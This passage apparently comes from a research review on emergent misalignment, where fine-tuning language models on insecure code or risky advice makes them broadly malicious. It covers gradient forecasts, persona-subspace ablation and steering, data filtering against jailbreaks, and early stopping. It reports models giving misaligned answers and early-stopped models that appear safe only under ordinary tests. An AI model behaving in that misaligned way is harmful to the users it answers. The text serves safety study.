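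The complete updates had much smaller cosines with the margin's initial gradient than any first step on text did. These updates came from models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, so the comparison with code is not exact. Still, the weight changes that produced misaligned models were mostly in directions other than that of the gradient.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients from insecure and educational code after subtracting the mean gradient, which can make a small difference look much larger. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before any fine-tuning, the resulting gradients were often orthogonal or opposed, although the answers were identical. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Giordani's result is therefore compatible with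 the much smaller difference described above if the request changes a small part of the gradient and leaves a large common part alone. Giordani also used only one matrix, the output projection of the last attention block.

The same experiment showed that the request changes the pattern of surprise across the answer's tokens. A new request, like an inoculation prompt, can change both the errors and the keys.

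### Which prompts move, and which data move them

To test whether the first step predicts later changes, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on each version of the code with three random seeds and measured the margins again at six points between step 20 and step 375. Across groups of prompts, the first-step readings correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80, and the relation was already as strong at step 20 as at the end. Most of the change also came early, with the average margin on insecure code rising by 37.4 nats in the first 20 steps and by only about 2 more in the remaining 355.

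The correlation is much less useful for comparing datasets than it looks. The readings from one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well, and educational code raised the average margin by 35 nats, compared with 39.5 for insecure code. Most of the forecast therefore reflects how easily each prompt's margin moves under any training, and only the small remainder helps a developer decide whether a dataset is safe.

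Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. After training on insecure code, between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, depending on the run. After training on educational code, the range was 4.5 to 8.0 percent. The first step correctly predicted that the margin would change slightly more for insecure code, but in this model the larger change did not lead to more misaligned answers.

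Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that a large rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers does not always make them common. Training on bad data from four subjects raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by an average of 128 nats, and training on an equal amount of harmless data from four subjects raised it by 115. But the first model gave misaligned answers 26.9 percent of the time, and the second only 1.0 percent. An aligned answer can become more probable at the same time, and a specific misaligned answer can become far more probable and still be very rare.

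First-step readings may be more useful for comparing prompts on the same data. Adding an inoculation prompt to the training examples reduced the push toward misalignment by slightly more than the difference between insecure and educational code. A scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Because the readings don't depend on the size of the errors, the reduction must come from a change in the direction of the step. Nadaf did not train these models to completion, so it is unknown whether the reduction would have lasted.

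### Removing a persona from the activations

Nadaf also tested whether misalignment depends on a structure that exists before fine-tuning. To look for one, he had the original model answer a question under a neutral prompt. He then ran that answer through the model twice, with prompts that described its writer as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer.

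The main directions of this difference form what he calls a persona subspace. He calculated one each for medicine, finance, sport and code. On a scale where 1 means identical, the four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces of the same size. Differences in writing style accounted for only about 18 percent of the structure they shared.

For the interventions, he used up to four directions at each of three layers in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. While fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, he subtracted the part of the activations in the subspace spanned by these directions on every forward pass, but he stopped doing so before testing the model. In separate runs, he left the activations alone and removed the same directions from the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream.

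| Change during training | Misaligned answers | Bad financial advice learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| None, training only the writing matrices | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace removed from their gradients | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the persona part of their gradients kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

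The opposite intervention also worked. When the main persona direction was added to the untouched model, the share of misaligned answers rose with the dose, up to 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect at these doses. This strongly supports the idea that the model could already represent something like a reckless author, and that activating this representation is enough to cause broad misalignment.

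The gradient result is compatible with the view that training writes misalignment into the weights. Blocking writes along the persona subspace did not reduce misalignment, but a write in another direction can reach that subspace indirectly. Suppose a vector has two components, the first of which represents the persona, and a filter prevents a matrix from writing to the first component. Training makes the matrix write 1 to the second component instead. If a later layer adds half of the second component to the first, the persona component still rises by 0.5 despite the filter. Subtracting the first component after that layer removes the rise.

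The two interventions also affect different parts of the write −gkᵀ. The gradient filter limits the output side, −g, in the matrices that write to the residual stream. Subtracting the subspace from the activations changes the inputs to later layers, and therefore their keys. It also stops error signals from passing back through those directions, which changes −g in earlier layers. A closer comparison would remove the persona directions from the input side of the matrices that read the residual stream, but the gradient experiment froze these matrices.

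The result counts against the claim that a developer can find the cause of misalignment by looking for the part of a weight change that points toward a known persona. That part made up only 0.3 percent of the weight change in the published misaligned models, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. The result does not contradict the general formula for a gradient step, but the memory view cannot predict it without an account of how later layers transform each write.

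The success of the activation experiment is also hard to interpret, because the model stopped learning the bad financial advice. Preventing broad misalignment is much less impressive if the model hasn't learned the advice that would cause it. The score for bad advice came from the same kind of alignment rating as the main result, so we can't tell from it whether the intervention removed malice in particular or the ability to play any bad character.

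The random control also had a weakness. It removed the same number of directions, but probably ones the model used less. However, the result stayed at 0.0 percent when Nadaf first removed the persona subspace's overlap with the model's ordinary assistant character.

Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model while it generated answers was less effective, reducing its misalignment rate only from 27.9 to 17.7 percent. All these experiments used LoRA on a single 14-billion-parameter model, so they do not show that the same subspace would be necessary in other models or with other fine-tuning methods.

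### Forecasts from activations

Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict which questions would get harmful answers afterward. Their measure of overlap between training and test prompts predicted how similarly the activations would shift, but it worked well only at the last token of each prompt. In the middle layer, it explained 84 percent of the variation at the last token, but only about 25 percent when activations were averaged over all the tokens.

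Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the alignment scores of the fine-tuned model's answers. They projected each test prompt's activations onto 150 random directions and fitted a regression from these projections to the scores. On held-out questions, the regression explained 22 to 52 percent of the variation in scores. They report that its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller, on a 100-point scale, than the error from guessing the average score every time.

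This is only partly a forecast, because the regression needs scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned. A developer could use it to estimate how the model would answer untested questions, but not to decide whether to train on a new dataset. Like the first-step readings, it mostly distinguishes between prompts. Some questions may simply be more likely to get harmful answers, since on the larger question sets the fine-tuned models' scores also had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the original pretrained model's.

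Other methods start from the training answers. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing them with the answers the model would give, along the direction of a trait. This resembles the delta rule, because an answer the model would have given anyway adds nothing. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method closer to a Hebbian write. It averages the untouched model's activations over the training data, adds a multiple of this average to the activations for each test prompt, and measures how likely the unwanted behaviour becomes. Data that contain nothing new to the model still contribute fully to the average. If fine-tuning writes the difference between the training answers and the model's own, a screen that subtracts the model's answers should be the better predictor, especially for data to which the model already assigns high probability.

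A direction that helps with screening may still be a poor target for a training penalty. According to Nadaf, *Persona Vectors* also penalized movement along a trait's direction during fine-tuning, but training produced the trait through other directions.

### Tracing misalignment through gradients

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful answers it causes in *Follow the Gradient*. For each training example, they calculated a compressed gradient in the model's last four blocks. To score how similar two examples are, they multiplied the output-side overlap by the input-side overlap in each matrix and added up the products, as in the formula (g·g′)(k·k′).

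They collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from models already fine-tuned on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by their similarity to those answers. The AUC is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Model used to calculate gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
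|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The high score for Mistral is not a forecast, because it comes from the fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, insecure examples were slightly less similar to the harmful answers than secure ones in Mistral. Fine-tuning apparently created most of the connection later found in the gradients, which is the problem with any forecast that assumes the gradients stay fixed. The scores also depend on which model's harmful answers are used as the target. With answers from Mistral, the AUC in the fine-tuned Qwen model fell from 0.604 to 0.247.

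Gradients from an untouched model worked better for a more direct kind of harm. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to compare 939,343 ordinary training examples with unsafe answers to harmful requests, then removed the most similar 20 percent. An automated attack succeeded against a larger Qwen model 37 percent of the time after training on the rest, compared with 47.7 percent after training on all the data. When another language model chose which 20 percent to remove, the success rate was 47.3 percent. Two other small models also became harder to attack.

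But the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed 40 percent of the data in a test on Llama 3.2 1B. The gradient score is probably most useful when the target behavior is closely related to the training data, such as complying with a request, and least useful when the two are far apart, as when training on code leads to malice.

### Predicting from what the data say

Reading the dataset may currently predict misalignment better than measuring its gradients. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built over 5,000 questions from combinations of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour. Each question asks whether fine-tuning the model on the dataset will raise the rate of the behaviour by more than harmless fine-tuning usually does.

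Language models that simply read examples and gave a probability did poorly, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. A more structured method reached 0.80 on unseen datasets and unseen, stronger models. It has a language model search the dataset for harmful patterns and rate how coherently they push toward each behaviour. A regression then combines these ratings with how often each behaviour has emerged in other training runs and how often the model shows it before fine-tuning.

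The regression relied almost entirely on the dataset's highest rating for any behaviour, which serves as a measure of how broadly the data push toward misbehaviour. This result fits the explanation that training instils a general bad character better than it fits a simple match between subjects. The memory view offers another explanation, which is that consistent bad answers produce errors that add up instead of cancelling. The forecast uses neither errors nor keys, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

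The forecast also predicts answers to multiple-choice questions rather than free conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data, models fine-tuned on the remaining data chose fewer misaligned options. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error.

### Stopping before the misalignment appears

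A developer without a reliable forecast can test the model during training and stop early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one run.

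In five of these seven runs, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before significant misalignment. In the other two, it had learned 75 and 87 percent. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, that checkpoint came at step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93 percent. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service did not provide checkpoints, so the researchers cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill.

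Early stopping failed for models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 percent of the task, and none could keep 90 percent of the task without misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because medical advice is much closer to their test questions about safety and harm. The overlap prediction gives the same order.

Misalignment appears later in training than insecure code, which can still fit the memory view that a write changes the trained answer and its neighbours at the same time. A small probability can stay small while its log-odds rise steadily. Suppose insecure code starts at a probability of 10 percent and a misaligned answer to another question starts at 0.01 percent, and every gain in the log-odds of insecure code raises the log-odds of the misaligned answer by half as much. When insecure code reaches 90 percent,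 the misaligned answer is still at 0.09 percent. When insecure code reaches 99.9 percent, the misaligned answer reaches about 1 percent. Both probabilities grow from the first step, but the success rate on the task is already high before the misalignment becomes visible.

Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern after training on risky financial advice. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment on their 320 questions about harmful topics. Stopping early would then reduce misalignment only by leaving the training loss higher.

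Schreiber and Goldstein's results under adversarial prompts suggest that some early-stopped models only look safe. Under these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, which suggests that training had already made misaligned answers more likely before the ordinary test could detect them. But the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was about as misaligned as a copy trained on secure code, so stopping early seems to have prevented most of the harm in that model.
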